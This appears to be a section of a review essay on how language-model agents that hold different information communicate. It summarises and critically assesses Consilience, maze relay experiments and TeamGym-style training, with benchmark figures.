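*Consilience*, the system that Babu and colleagues built for hidden profiles, chooses each speaker and tells it what kind of contribution to make. Before each turn, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. From these reports and the transcript, the system estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how much repetition and new evidence the last message contains, how long the discussion has run, and whether the group has become confident on little evidence.

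A controller then picks one of four requests. It can ask the member who disagrees most with the group either to challenge the leading option or to explain its own view. Or it can ask the member who has spoken least for either a relevant fact that nobody has shared yet or the facts that best distinguish the options.

The system tries out all four requests before committing to one. For each request, the agents draft replies and update their estimates, and the system scores the results with a weighted sum of the six measures. It keeps the controller's choice if that choice scores nearly as well as the best request, and otherwise switches to the best one.

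Earlier discussions determine what counts as "nearly as well". With 19 earlier discussions and a target of 90%, the system ranks the discussions by how far the controller's choice fell short of the best one and takes the 18th smallest shortfall as its limit. In a new discussion of the same kind, the controller's choice then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that limit. The guarantee applies only to the system's own score, not to whether the group gets the right answer.

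Averaged over 12 models, agents using the version with simple fixed rules solved 83% of HiddenBench tasks. Agents using ordinary discussion solved 27%, and those that had all the facts but didn't talk solved 70%. On the trip-planning benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 50% to 65%.

The HiddenBench comparison probably does not use identical tasks. The system's scores all match whole numbers out of 45, while nearly all the comparison scores match whole numbers out of 195, which would be 65 tasks run three times. The system also takes more computation than ordinary discussion, which needs only one draft per turn.

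*Consilience* does improve communication, since every fact still has to come from an agent's own message. But the way it selects requests may matter less than the requests themselves. Accuracy stayed high when Babu and colleagues picked at random among the requests that passed the limit. Removing the request for distinguishing facts did the most damage, and removing the request for unshared facts also did a lot. Those requests also reveal that some members know things the others don't.

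In an earlier system, agents worked out for themselves what to ask. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry*, gave each agent access to one person's messages or schedule. Before talking to its partner, an agent writes a plan with blanks for the facts it needs, such as the longest activity on the other person's schedule. It asks about the blanks, fills them in as answers arrive, and then compares its plan with its partner's.

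Agents using leading models of early 2024, such as GPT-4, averaged 50.5% on the accompanying benchmark and 22.8% on its hardest task. Those scores are now dated, and they don't by themselves show how much the plan contributed.

The plan helps agents notice missing information and ask for it without giving them any new facts, so where it works, it improves communication. It works best when the question reveals what is missing. For example, an agent looking for the longest activity knows that it needs the other schedules, but an agent in the evacuation problem has no reason to include a blank for a dam in its plan.

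### Openings and probabilities in the mazes

The maze experiments produced two repairs, one for the start of a conversation and one for the content of the messages. In the relay tests by Davidson and colleagues, a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. When two weak models started instead and o3 replaced one of them after two, four, six or eight turns, o3 helped less the later it took over.

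With only half the map, o3 couldn't send a complete solution in its first message, so the gain presumably comes from the clear start it gave the conversation. A one-message relay therefore improves communication, although the weak models can't provide that start themselves. When o3 stays for more turns, it also solves more of the maze, so it is harder to tell what causes any gain.

Shi and colleagues replaced free conversation with short messages about the next move. An agent sent either the move it preferred or a probability for each possible move, and the agents took four turns before choosing. A maze counted as solved only if every move on the route was right.

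Asking GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano for probabilities worked no better than asking them to name a move. Shi and colleagues then used 100 mazes with known solutions to train the kind of correction they had analysed in theory. On 30 new mazes, the corrected probabilities at least doubled the success rate of each of the four models tested.

A small improvement in the accuracy of each move can double the chance of a perfect route, because the improvements compound. On a route of ten moves, raising the accuracy of each move from 80% to 86% raises the chance of a perfect route from 11% to 22%.

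Some of the gain also comes from the layout of the mazes, which run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaces any forecast favoring up or left with even odds on down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction, so the pair mostly learned about the mazes from the repair, and their communication improved little. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, so the messages probably did become more useful to the partner.

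Sending more text didn't help, even when the receiving model could easily do the task. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano each received their partner's full response, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of them alone with the whole map.

### Training agents to work together

Prompts and steering have to be added to each new system, whereas training could build better behavior into the model itself, as fine-tuning on scripts attempted to do for role-play. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained teams of three small models to solve competition mathematics. The first drafts a solution, the second can run code, and the third gives the answer. Another model scores every action from 0 to 10, because the final answer alone doesn't show which agent was responsible for getting it right or wrong.

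After training, scores rose by 5.0 to 17.5 points when the agents could see the earlier work, and by 3.9 to 5.8 points when each agent saw only the output of the one before it. The tests used 30 and 32 problems, so each problem is worth about three points and the smaller gains amount to one or two problems. The first agent also has the complete question from the start. The training may have only made the agents better at mathematics, so the gains are weak evidence that they learned to share facts.

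Park and colleagues' training is more relevant here because the participants in *TeamGym* start with different information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it leads to a higher reward. The reward was the score GPT-5.5 gave the final decision, with nothing extra for asking for information or sharing it.

On 36 commercial contracts, training the coordinator and the participants together raised the score from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator learned to question every participant in all 36 problems, up from 81% of them, and to keep its questions short. Training the participants first and the coordinator afterwards raised the score about as much, to 23.3%, but the coordinator's questions grew from 14 words to 48, and its first question usually copied out the whole problem.

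Neither kind of training helped much with new contracts. On 26 merger agreements, the jointly trained coordinator again questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The ability to find or use the relevant clauses did not carry over. Park and colleagues also chose the best version of the model by its results on the 36 contracts, which makes the original gain look larger than it would on new ones.

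Results were better on finance problems without a coordinator, where scores rose after training from 21.9% to 41.1% on one validation set and from 57.1% to 69.5% on another. To find out what had improved, Park and colleagues had the original model decide from the trained model's conversations, and the trained model decide from the original model's. The trained model's conversations raised scores by about seven points whichever model decided. The trained model decided no better than the original, so on these problems training had improved the communication but not the final judgement.

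The improvement was less clear for larger teams. For one set of problems, the model had trained on teams of two or three, and its score on new problems with four participants rose from 33.5% to 41.1%. More participants spoke, and more runs reached a decision. But the share of key facts mentioned in the conversation did not rise significantly, and when GPT-5.5 made every decision, the new conversations were no better than the old ones. Letting everyone speak was always a good policy in these problems because each participant held exactly one key fact. The same policy would have hurt in the tax problems, where participants without key facts did most of the harm.
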